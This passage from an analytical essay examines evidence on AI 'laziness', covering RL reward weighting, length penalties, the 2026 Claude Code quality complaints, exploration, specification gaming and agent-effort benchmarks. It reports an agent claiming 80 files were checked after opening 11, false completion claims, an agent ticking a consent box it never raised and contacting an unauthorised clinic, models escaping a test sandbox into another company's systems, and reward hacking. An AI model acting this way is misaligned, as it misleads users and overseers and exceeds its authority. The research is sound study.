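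Other training methods avoid this weighting. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes one that divides the whole group's total by a single shared number, so the number of turns in a run does not shrink the update for each turn. Length still affects the advantage, because the method averages rewards over turns instead of runs. If a group consists of a 2-turn success and a 6-turn failure, the average is 0.25. If the success takes 6 turns and the failure takes 2, the average is 0.75, and the success gets a much smaller advantage. Small decisions about averaging can affect how strongly training reinforces short and long runs, even when the designers did not intend to reward either.

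### Weighting and charging for tokens

The same issue arises within a single answer. Some training programs divide the update by the number of tokens in the answer. A right answer of 100 tokens then gets three times as much reinforcement per token as a right answer of 300 tokens, and a wrong answer of 300 tokens gets a third of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 100. Zhang and colleagues explain that a method called Dr. GRPO omits this division because it favours short answers among the right ones and needlessly long answers among the wrong ones. Weighting by turns should produce the same pattern.

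Tripling the number of turns in a run cuts its weight to a third, and tripling the number of tokens in an answer does the same. But a conversation has far fewer turns than tokens, so one extra turn matters more than one extra token. Going from 2 turns to 3 cuts the weight by a third, while going from 200 tokens to 201 cuts it by about 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues are therefore only partly right to believe that the smaller number of turns makes the bias much stronger for turns than for tokens.

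An explicit length penalty is more straightforward. Designers subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each token. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. A method that uses 1,000 tokens and is right 95% of the time earns 0.85 on average. A method that uses 200 tokens earns 0.83 if it is right 85% of the time, and 0.88 if it is right 90% of the time. Training should therefore favour the short method in the second case but not in the first. Judged by right answers alone, the resulting policy is lazy, because it accepts lower accuracy when the penalty it avoids is larger than the reward it loses.

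Such a penalty can also teach a model to give up on hard questions. If 1,000 tokens of work give only a 5% chance of success, the average reward is −0.05, which is worse than the almost zero reward for a one-line wrong answer. A designer could avoid this by applying the penalty only to right answers.

A length penalty also continues to affect training after the model has mastered a task. If every answer in a group is right and there is no penalty, the advantages are all zero, so dividing them by the number of tokens has no effect. With a penalty, shorter answers still get higher rewards, so training keeps shortening answers. If a model's answers get steadily shorter on questions it already answers correctly, the cause is therefore more likely to be a length penalty than a problem with normalisation.

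### Human raters and token bills

Developers can have commercial reasons to encourage both long and short answers. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, a report for Fortune, quotes Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon. According to Singhal, human raters tended to prefer longer answers because they looked more thorough, and models learned to write at length. Long answers cost more, so developers then encouraged brevity. If developers push brevity too far, Singhal says, models start to do less than users asked for.

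Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, also points to cost. He told Fortune that developers train models to solve problems without using too much computation, "for obvious economic reasons", and that this can conflict with users' instructions. Neither Bengio nor Singhal gives measurements. Both explanations involve a pressure that developers add, rather than a preference for low effort that arises from gradient descent itself.

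Bengio also uses "laziness" more broadly, for reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways that the designers did not intend. In one of Bengio's examples, a model saves effort by making up research results instead of doing the research. But reward hacking can also take more effort than failing the task would. Nolan mentions OpenAI models that broke out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of the company Hugging Face, apparently in search of information about the test.

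The report's clearest example of missing work comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, 80 files to check and correct. The agent reported finishing all 80 but had opened only 11. This saved effort, but we can't tell from the anecdote why it happened. The agent might have lost track of the list or learned that confident reports earn good ratings.

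### The Claude Code complaints

A dispute about Claude Code in early 2026 provides much more detail. In April, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chip company AMD, published an audit of the team's work with the agent. The audit covered 6,852 sessions, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning, according to the Vietnamese news report *Phân tích 6.852 phiên làm việc, giám đốc AI của AMD* from CafeF.

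The audit found that the average number of times Claude read code before making a change fell from 6.6 to two by the end of March. The team's automatic check for what TechRadar describes as giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission found no cases before 8 March and about ten a day from then until the end of the month. Laurenzo concluded that Claude was reasoning less and therefore choosing the action that took the least effort.

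One finding fits that conclusion poorly. Claude had also started to rewrite whole files instead of editing the relevant lines, which CafeF calls a clear sign of laziness. Rewriting a file may avoid the work of finding the right place to edit, but it normally takes many more output tokens. Whether Claude was saving effort depends on whether effort means reasoning, reading or writing.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the product.

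| Dates in 2026 | Change | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | Shorter waits and lower token use | Slightly worse results in Anthropic's tests, and complaints from users |
| 26 March to 10 April | Deletion of old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour, which a bug then repeated on every turn | Faster return to old sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
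| 16 to 20 April | Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 in a final answer | Less wordy output | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

With the first change, Anthropic deliberately gave up some quality to gain speed and save tokens. It writes that longer thinking generally gives better output and that it chose medium effort as a compromise, which it later called the wrong one. The bug had no such benefit. It made Claude seem careless while probably using up customers' allowances faster, because the system could no longer reuse stored work from earlier requests. Anyone who judged effort from the quality of the output would have concluded that Claude was using less of the allowance, when it was probably using more.

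The dates also rule out part of the explanation in Nolan's report, that an attempt to make the model more concise contributed to the problems in the audit. The 25-word limit began on 16 April, after the period the audit covered. The lower default fits the dates much better, since problems began to appear in the check four days after that default took effect. The bug could have contributed only in the last days of March.

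The audit also claimed that the depth of Claude's reasoning had already fallen by about 67% in late February, which none of the three changes explains. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News that one possible cause was adaptive thinking, which Anthropic had introduced on 9 February and which lets the model decide how long to reason. He also suggested that the audit had underestimated the amount of reasoning, because a display setting had removed it from the stored transcripts without affecting the reasoning itself.

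A commenter who claimed to be the audit's author rejected this, saying the problem persisted with effort at its maximum and adaptive thinking switched off. If so, the lower default cannot fully explain it. Anthropic denies ever intentionally degrading its models. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because they cannot see the models' full reasoning.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that the three changes left the underlying model weights the same. Claude Code could therefore become less thorough because of its settings alone, without retraining. Training still matters, since a model has to learn how to respond to an effort setting. Adaptive thinking comes closest to an agent that chooses its own level of effort, but Anthropic does not explain in its account whether the training for it included a penalty for using tokens.

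The commercial pressure also depends on pricing. Every extra token costs the developer money under a flat subscription but brings in revenue under usage-based pricing. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic had moved business customers to usage-based pricing, which one analyst thought could triple heavy users' bills. Earlier that month, Cherny had announced a test of high effort as the default for business customers. Anthropic then restored the high default for everyone, including subscribers, after users said they preferred better results to shorter waits. This makes it less likely that the developer's costs determined how hard Claude worked, which the business test on its own might have suggested.

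## When ease of learning produces inactive or minimal behaviour

In reinforcement learning, ease of learning can lead to low effort even when the reward doesn't penalise effort. An agent can learn only from rewards it has received, and it is more likely to reach a quick success by chance than one that takes longer.

### Finding a solution by chance

An untrained agent acts more or less at random until it earns a reward. Suppose it has four actions, and one particular sequence of three opens a door. Random play produces that sequence once in 4³ = 64 tries on average, and a particular sequence of ten once in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 tries. If both sequences open the door and earn the same reward, the odds are about 16,000 to 1 that the agent finds the shorter one first.

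Training then widens the gap. Suppose the agent now takes the first step of the quick solution 95% of the time, and the ten-step solution begins with a different action. The agent used to try that action in a quarter of episodes but now tries it in about 1.7%, so it will find the longer solution only once in about 16 million tries. An observer would see an agent that always takes the quick way, although its designers never penalized it for taking more steps.

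The same arithmetic makes some video games very hard for AI. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) discusses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must get down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder to reach the first key. The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of getting past each obstacle, and random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

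This is the best support so far for P3, the premise that what is easy to learn takes little effort to carry out, if effort means the number of steps.

### Limits of the calculation

The calculation implies an advantage for short solutions, whether active or inactive. If one of the four actions is to stand still, an agent acting at random moves most of the time, and its chance of standing still for ten steps in a row is about one in a million, the same as for any other ten-step sequence. Long inactivity becomes easy to learn only because a network can store it as one rule, "stand still", and apply it everywhere. But "follow the bright line" is also one rule, which is how the corridor robot could easily learn a 50-step route.

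The number of solutions matters too. If 16,384 different ten-step sequences open the door, random play is as likely to hit one of them as to hit the single three-step sequence.

The odds also change when rewards arrive along the way. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, worked out every possible state of 155 game environments, some with tens of millions of states. The worst case in theory is the one above, where a single sequence earns all the reward, but most of the games were much easier. In 104 of them, an agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action that would earn the most reward on average if it pressed buttons at random afterwards. PPO, a popular training method, found a perfect policy in 80 of these 104 games and in only 15 of the other 51.

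For example, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ training steps for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, but PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million. A long solution can therefore be easy to find if each correct step improves the results of random play afterwards. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends this approach to games that involve chance, and again finds that it predicts how well standard methods do.

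Designers can also make a long solution easier to find by starting the agent near the end of it. Salimans and Chen started each episode from a point in a recorded game, first right in front of the key and then further and further back, so the agent had only a little more to learn at each stage. If success takes N exact steps, this makes training time grow roughly with N² instead of exponentially. For 20 steps with two choices each, N² is 400, while the number of possible sequences is about a million. Their agent eventually played for about 12 minutes and scored 74,500, more than the score in the recorded game.

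Pretraining can reverse the order. A language model pretrained on many repair manuals does not try actions at random. Suppose it takes each step of a familiar ten-step repair correctly 90% of the time, but each step of an odd three-step trick only 5% of the time. It would then complete the repair in about 35% of attempts and the trick in one in 8,000, so training will almost certainly reward the longer solution first. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that their measure could predict how much a pretrained starting policy would help, which none of the rival measures they tested did well.

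Finally, a solution with few steps may use a lot of energy. The delivery robot's five-step sprint used twice the energy of its ten-step walk. With four actions to choose from at each step, random exploration would produce a particular five-step sequence once in 1,024 tries and a ten-step one once in about a million, so it would find the sprint first.

Computation depends more closely on the number of steps, because a fixed network does about the same amount of arithmetic at each step. But an agent that can reason for any length of time before acting may use more computation on three clever moves than on ten routine ones.

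### The lazy-agent problem

Learning can also produce real idleness when several agents train as a team. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) named this the lazy-agent problem. One agent learns something useful while a second is still unskilled. The second agent's exploration interferes with the first and lowers their shared reward, so training teaches the second agent to be inactive.

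Suppose two robots share a corridor, and their reward is the number of parcels they deliver between them. The first robot has learned the job and delivers 10 parcels per episode if nothing blocks it. When the second robot wanders about, the first delivers 2 fewer parcels and the second delivers half a parcel, on average, so the team scores 8.5. When the second robot stands still, the team scores 10. With practice, the second robot could deliver 8 parcels without blocking the first, and the team would score 18. But every correction early in training pushes the second robot towards standing still, which prevents it from getting that practice.

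Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team rewarded by the number of goals. When the weaker player shoots, the result is usually worse than when the stronger one does, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. That player may still run as much as before. The training discourages shooting because of its results, not the energy it takes.

Sunehag and colleagues trained pairs of agents in small mazes, where each agent could see only its surroundings. In one task, Fetch, the agents had to pick up objects and deliver them. In another, Checkers, one agent earned the team 10 points for each apple and lost it 10 for each lemon, while the other earned or lost only 1. The best plan in Checkers was for the second agent to clear away the lemons and leave the apples to its partner. None of the tasks penalised the agents for moving. The researchers trained each design ten times,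 for 50,000 episodes each time.

The obvious way to train two agents on a shared reward is to treat them as a single agent, with one network choosing both sets of actions. This often left one agent working and the other idle. Training the agents separately on the shared reward caused a different problem, because each agent got credit for things its partner did out of its sight.

Their remedy is to split the team's expected reward into a sum:

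Q ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Here Q is the reward the team can expect from now on, h₁ is what the first agent has seen and done so far, a₁ is its next action, and h₂ and a₂ are the same for the second agent. Training adjusts the two parts, Q₁ and Q₂, so that their sum matches the reward the team actually gets. Suppose the reward tends to rise when the second agent reaches an object that the first cannot see. h₁ contains no information about this, so the sum can match only if Q₂ rises for the actions that led there. Each agent then chooses the action that maximises its own part.

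This worked better than the other two designs, but in the single-corridor version of Fetch, one agent could still end up idle unless the two agents also shared their weights. Sharing weights probably helps because whatever one agent learns, the other can also do, so neither stays clumsy for long.

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, put more emphasis on misplaced credit. In one of their tasks, four agents hunt two moving prey, and any two agents can make a capture together. All four then receive 5 points, even an agent on the far side of the grid. Training makes that agent more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing, whether it was standing still or pacing up and down.

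Their solution keeps each agent's reward if the agent seems to have helped and sets it to zero otherwise. In the hunting task, an agent counts as having helped if it could see prey just before the capture. Their shorter paper, *Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports that agents trained this way took a larger part in the work. Ordinary independent agents solved the hunting task almost as well despite cooperating less. But in a second task, where up to four agents had to cut down a tree together, these ordinary agents never reached the best score.

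Both of these tasks subtracted a small amount of reward for every step. This penalty does not explain the idleness, because a team with idle members usually takes more steps and so loses more reward. The case of the language-model team that Zhang and colleagues studied is less clear, because their training gave extra weight to runs with fewer turns.

### Whether the idle agent is lazy

The idle robot in the corridor does less than it could, and its team delivers 10 parcels instead of 18. It learned to stand still because, given what it could do at the time, this got the team more reward. During training, it never had a choice between saving itself some walking and the team making 8 more deliveries, so an observer would be wrong to infer from the lost deliveries that it strongly prefers to avoid effort.

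An experimenter can distinguish the two cases more clearly by halving the energy that movement takes. A lazy robot should then move more, but the idle robot should not change, because energy played no part in how it learned to stand still. The experimenter should also give the idle robot a strong reason to work, for instance by removing the first robot so that the second has to make every delivery itself. If it still stands in the corridor, it probably lacks the skill to deliver parcels.

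A better test is to make idleness require effort. If the corridor sloped, a robot would have to run its motors constantly to stay out of its partner's way. Under the same training, the second robot should learn to hold its position on the slope, using energy but still delivering nothing.

By this standard, the agents described as lazy in these teams are not lazy. They are inactive because of how learning works, and their inactivity may waste much of the team's potential, but it is not evidence that they would avoid effort elsewhere.

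### The claw and the brick

Two well-known cases of robots cheating look like better evidence of laziness. In the first, a simulated robot hand had to learn to grasp a ball. It was trained without a hand-written reward, using a method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one, a program works out a reward that would explain these choices, and the agent trains on that reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand moved between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

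Hovering in front of a ball is less work than grasping and lifting it, and is also likely to be easier to learn. Any position on the line between the camera and the ball looks about right, while a real grasp also needs the right depth. The learning-order claim and the effort claim therefore both predict the cheat. OpenAI does not report how soon the cheat appeared or how much the hand moved. Because the people judging the clips apparently approved of the fake grasp as much as they would have approved of a real one, an agent with no tendency to save effort could have learned the same behaviour.

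In the brick case, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* describes failures they met while designing the reward, including an agent that flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) made the case famous. In its account, the arm was rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face, and flipping the brick was easier than stacking it. According to a correction in a comment under the forum version, the arm instead received a fixed reward once the bottom face was more than 3 cm up, so extra height added no reward. This fits the design that Popov and colleagues eventually used, which gave a reward of 0.25 when the brick was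 at least 3 cm above the table and 1 when the bricks were stacked.

If the faulty version gave similar rewards, the arm was getting only a quarter of what was available. Other results in the same paper suggest that this was because it had never received the larger reward, not because it was lazy. Even without the flipping cheat, arms rewarded only for reaching, grasping and stacking learned to grasp and then got no further, probably because they had never stacked a brick.

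Popov and colleagues then made stacking easier to find. When they rewarded only stacking and began every episode with both bricks on the table, no arm learned anything. When they started episodes at random points in another controller's successful attempt, every arm learned to stack within a million steps. They also shortened the training episodes, but neither change reduced the work of stacking from the table. The arms had failed to stack because training had not found the solution. Once it had, they did the extra work, and a trained arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 tests from random starting positions.

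The same paper describes a case that looks even more like reluctance. One agent held on to its brick instead of stacking it. Letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began, so the agent kept the reward it was already getting. It was not saving effort by doing so, since holding a brick in the air also takes effort.

An experimenter could separate the two claims by rebuilding the claw task so that the hiding place was far from the hand and the ball was close. Cheating would then take more movement than grasping. If the hand still learned to hide the ball, and learned this sooner than grasping, ease of learning would be the better explanation.

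Some cheats involve a lot of movement. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat in a racing game that was supposed to finish the course quickly but earned points for hitting green blocks on the way. It learned to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. They also warn that better training methods may find intricate cheats that weaker ones would miss, so a shortcut need not be easy to find. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation put a lot of effort into learning how the evaluation scored them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

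### When easy does mean little effort

Ease of learning is a fair guide to low effort in some training set-ups. For the exploration argument to work, most of the following should be true:

- The agent starts with nearly random actions, without habits from pretraining or human examples.
- It receives no reward until it succeeds, so partial progress along a longer route earns nothing.
- The short solution is not heavily outnumbered by longer ones, and no simple rule makes a long one easy.
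- The longer solutions earn no more than the short one, or the agent stops exploring before it finds them.
- Effort means steps, or something that rises with steps.

A small game-playing agent that trains from scratch and receives one reward at the end of each level may meet all five conditions, but a language-model agent normally fails the first.

Idleness in a team requires different conditions. The agents must share a reward, one must learn faster than the other, and the slower one's mistakes must reduce the team's reward more than its occasional successes increase it. Giving each robot its own corridor could be enough to make the idle one start working, even if its route were twice as long.

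Both arguments also apply only to situations that occur in training. If a shorter route opens after training, the ease with which the agent found the first route gives it no reason to switch.

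## How much effort language-model agents make

Language-model agents do not start from random behaviour, so the arguments about exploration are little help in predicting how hard they will work. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured their effort more directly and found that some agents stop with the job half done, while others carry on long after they should have stopped.

### Stopping early

In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) tested agents on the administrative side of American health care, using 47 simulated cases built from real ones. In one, a patient needs a new walker, and the agent has to find out which of two insurance plans will pay for it, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. The agent can take up to 150 actions and closes the case with an action called "finish". Fourteen models attempted every case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs.

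In 1,053 of these runs, the agent missed at least one required outcome. In 744 of those (71%), it called finish with required work still open, and in only 219 it ran out of actions. The agents had usually started the work, since only 3% of the early finishes came before the agent had changed anything in the simulated world, for example by placing an order.

Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that the main problem is working out which steps lead to the outcome. When they gave Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 a series of steps known to solve each case, both models usually did the work. The share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark.

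This is good evidence against a reluctance to carry out long tasks, at least in those two models. It is weaker evidence against a reluctance to plan, because a list of steps both supplies missing information and saves the agent from working them out. In another experiment, Vasudevan and colleagues made the work easier by removing delays, deadlines and irrelevant contacts. A lazy agent should then have finished more often, but success rates fell to 22.0% for Gemini and 32.6% for Muse Spark. The researchers suggest that some of these obstacles may have given the agents useful information.

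Some agents may have wrongly believed that they had finished. Of 717 final reports that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 came from runs with required work left to do. Such claims were true 88% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 30% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents never received an accurate list of the remaining work, which would have helped to show whether they had lost track of it or simply stopped.

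Agents can also save effort by skipping required steps. In 254 of the 921 runs that reached every outcome, the agent broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a permission it needed. One patient who wanted a mobility scooter let the agent sign a form for the primary care office. The agent ticked a box stating that the patient had reviewed when this authority would end, although it had never raised the subject. It later booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic that the patient had not authorised it to contact.

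Vasudevan and colleagues argue that agents do not break rules to save effort, because runs that broke rules averaged 80 steps and valid runs averaged 56. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because a longer run gives an agent more chances to break a rule, and leaving out a question saves a little work however long the rest of the run is. The scooter case is more persuasive. The agent had already written to the patient to ask for consent, so it could have added the missing question to the same message with almost no extra work.

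The evidence on short answers is much thinner. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay, and a DeepSeek model wrote 130. When also told to be as detailed as possible, they wrote 988 and 712, so they were able to write more than they first did. Forgetting is also an unlikely cause, since GPT-4o remembered 12 facts correctly through about 140 turns of distracting conversation in another of the paper's experiments.

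However, the paper's table of results covers only five pairs of answers, from three prompts and from models that are now old. The two conditions differed in how randomly the models chose words, as well as in the extra instruction. In one pair, the supposedly detailed answer was shorter, at 269 words compared with 299. The scores for missing content relied partly on keywords. The suggestion that training for brevity caused the problem is a guess, and a calculation in the paper offers a simpler explanation for missing parts. A model that follows each of ten instructions 90% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all ten only 35% of the time, even if it has no tendency to save effort.

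### Thinking for too long

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and some of it is overthinking, meaning reasoning tokens that do not improve the answer. To measure this, Guan, Li and colleagues (*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, 2026) collected 16 chains of thought for each question from six open models. They cut each chain at intervals of roughly 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64.3% of the thinking came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end of the chain was 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

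The 9-point loss is probably an overestimate, because Guan and colleagues picked the best cut after seeing the results. Suppose a model would be right half the time at each of 30 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, luck alone would give the best cut a score of about 75%, and the model would seem to lose 25 points by the end. Luck matters less when a model nearly always gets a question right. On MATH500's mathematics problems, 78.8% of the thinking came after the peak, but the loss was only 1.83 points.

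A model also cannot observe its own accuracy while it is thinking, and a check that changes nothing may still be worth making. But overthinking has another cause, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Anti-Length Shift* by selecting problems that a model already solved every time at the start of training. The advantages on these problems were therefore zero, but the model's answers to them still became longer as training continued, as did its answers to similar problems outside the training set.

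Wu and colleagues explain this as a spill-over from hard problems:

1. On a hard problem, a model that writes "wait" or "however" and tries another approach is more likely to reach the right answer.
2. Training therefore makes the model more likely to write such words.
3. The same weights handle every problem, so the model also writes these words more often on easy ones.
4. Each such word tends to begin another stretch of reasoning, even if the model has already found the answer.

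During training, these words became more common on both easy and hard problems, especially the hard ones. This fits the explanation, but longer answers would contain more of most words anyway. A better test would be to train a copy of the model without the hard problems and see whether its answers to easy problems still grew longer. The training formula also divides by answer length, which favours long wrong answers. That could add to the growth on hard problems, but some kind of spill-over would still be needed to explain the growth on easy ones.

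Their remedy changes only the longest answers to problems that the model always solves. The training program truncates any answer more than three standard deviations longer than average, then regrades it. Suppose 32 correct answers have an average length of 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 200. An answer of 1,900 tokens is cut off at token 1,600 and loses its conclusion, so its reward falls from 1 to 0. Its advantage becomes about −5.5, and training strongly discourages it.

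The cut affected only about 0.5% of answers, yet on a set of competition problems the smallest model's average answer shrank from 15,498 tokens to 3,342, while its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1%. Part of the reduction probably came from a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer during training. Even so, the original model wrote far more than it needed to. It behaved as if the length of an answer did not affect its reward, which is true in training without a length penalty.

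### Acting when no action is needed

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents 200 reports of already-fixed bugs in real software. The agents should have left the code alone, though they could add tests or documentation. Across five models, the agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

The instructions had a large effect. The table gives the percentage of cases in which two models correctly left the code unchanged.

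| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Edit the code to deal with the report | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is absent | 80.5 | 88.5 |

When Gloaguen and colleagues raised GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning setting from low to extra high, its score rose only from 61.5% to 65.8%, and each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points.

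A needless edit could still be a way of saving effort, because checking whether a bug exists may take longer than changing a few lines. Claude reproduced the bug report before editing in 30.0% of the runs that ended in a needless change, compared with 49.2% of those that did not. However, recognising that the bug was already fixed did not always stop Claude from changing the code. It recognised this in 79.5% of runs with the third instruction in the table and 81.0% with the fourth, but it left the code alone much more often with the fourth, which presented doing nothing as an acceptable result. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning causes the problem, because nearly all the training tasks require a change.

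Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, found a similar bias in a wider range of work. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks, and the two versions in each pair differed in a single detail. The agent should do the task in the first version and refuse or ask a question in the second, for instance because two instructions conflict or a necessary tool has failed. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. On average, seventeen models handled the first version correctly 80.6% of the time and the second 59.1%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

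Refusing usually takes fewer steps than finishing a job, so an agent that mainly saved effort should have refused too often. Skipped checks also don't fully explain the failures. In tasks with conflicting instructions, the conflict was visible before the agent used any tool, yet the models responded correctly only 41% of the time. In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent.

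Some of the failures looked more like idleness. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have refused, it took no critical action but did not explain that it was refusing. In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have held back. Within a model, success at the task in one half of a pair was almost unrelated to success at refusing in the other.

### Searching a source that has failed

An agent may waste effort because it doesn't notice that its work is useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes stopped returning relevant text. After each search, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful. The original conversation continued without this question, so asking it could not affect what the agent did next.

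When the tool had failed, the seven models Zhang and colleagues tested called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven models answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one on its own. When the researchers made it answer at this point, it got 114 right.

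The agents' persistence may have been reasonable, because the original prompt did not mention that they had only eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. When the prompt included this information, three small models usually answered, but mostly on their last action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the number of actions to 16, these models answered on the sixteenth. They made about twice as many searches but did not get more answers right than before.

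Another condition deducted 0.05 points for each search and awarded 1 point for a right answer. The small models still waited until the end to answer. A lazy agent would have responded to the penalty, and even an agent indifferent to effort should have stopped sooner, because answering after five useless results was right 15% to 17% of the time, compared with at most 7% if the models continued. Claude Haiku 4.5 did respond to the penalty, but by answering almost every question, whether or not it had found good evidence.

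A rule outside the model did help. After the agent had judged five results useless, the program removed every option except answering. Claude Haiku 4.5's average success, including cases where the tool worked or recovered, rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. The agents had the information they needed to stop but did not act on it.

### Choosing between shorter and longer tasks

The most direct evidence that models avoid some kinds of work comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which 20 models chose between two versions of a task and then had to do the one they chose. The shorter version had *n* items and the longer one had 2*n*. The researchers offered no reward for either choice and randomized the order of the versions.

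Three tasks were tedious: converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Most choices ranged from 5 items versus 10 to 80 items versus 160. The numbers were smaller for metaphors because each one takes more words. Each model made 900 choices.

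For each model and task, Wang and colleagues fitted the curve

P(choose the shorter version) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b log₂T)))

where T is the average number of tokens the shorter version takes, including any reasoning, and a and b are fitted numbers. They averaged each curve over the same range of lengths and subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. If a model chose the shorter version 70% of the time for tedious tasks and 45% of the time for creative ones, for example, its gap would be 0.25.

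The models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models. The correlation between the difference and a general measure of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that did not reason, though the second figure could be due to chance in so small a group.

Token saving alone cannot explain the gap. The longer version takes about twice as many tokens, so choosing the shorter one saves about T tokens, whatever the task. If only token count affected the choice, an agent would be just as likely to save 400 tokens on metaphors as on temperatures. The more capable reasoning models also chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks but the longer version more often for creative ones, and a penalty on tokens would not make a model choose to write more.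 The agents could still have a small preference for saving tokens in addition to whatever causes the gap.

Wang and colleagues call the cause tedium aversion and point out that it conflicts with training models to be helpful and with selling them to do dull work. But several other explanations are possible.

One possible explanation is that the models avoided lists with many items. They could see how many items each version had, but not how many tokens it would take. A converted temperature usually takes fewer tokens than a crossword clue. If a temperature takes 5 tokens and a clue takes 10, a 400-token answer contains 80 temperatures or 40 clues. A model that avoided long lists would then choose the shorter version more often for temperatures. This would not explain why the more capable reasoning models chose longer creative lists.

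The risk of mistakes is another possible explanation. A model that converts 99% of temperatures correctly has a 45% chance of getting all 80 right, but only a 20% chance with 160, whereas a joke acronym has no single right answer. A model trained to be accurate might therefore prefer fewer conversions even if it had no tendency to avoid extra work. More capable models should make fewer mistakes, though, which would shrink the gap unless they were also better at recognising the risk.

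The models may also have picked up the preference from human text, which often describes repetitive work as boring. Wang and colleagues could not test this because they lacked versions of the models from before the developers trained them as assistants. Testing those versions would show whether the preference comes from human text or from later training.

Whatever the cause, the more capable models were not generally idle. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues told the models they had some free time and gave them a computer terminal, web access and a way to end the session. The more capable models used more turns and tools. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to make mathematical pictures, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The models might have taken the message as a request to produce something, but a model that strongly avoided effort could have ended the session at once.

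*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dislike of repetitive work in five older models. When asked to rate their motivation for tasks from 0 to 100, the models gave low ratings to repetitive or exhausting ones. When they chose consistently between two tasks in separate conversations, the chosen task had a rating about 12 points higher on average. However, the low-rated tasks included counting to a billion, which a model might avoid because it cannot do it.

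### Offers of reward and instructions to try harder

People who are doing less than they could will often do more for money. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested this on 23 language models with eight tasks that economists use to measure effort in people, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. The models were right 68.6% of the time when they were promised $0.50 for each right answer, and 68.1% of the time when they were told they would not be paid.

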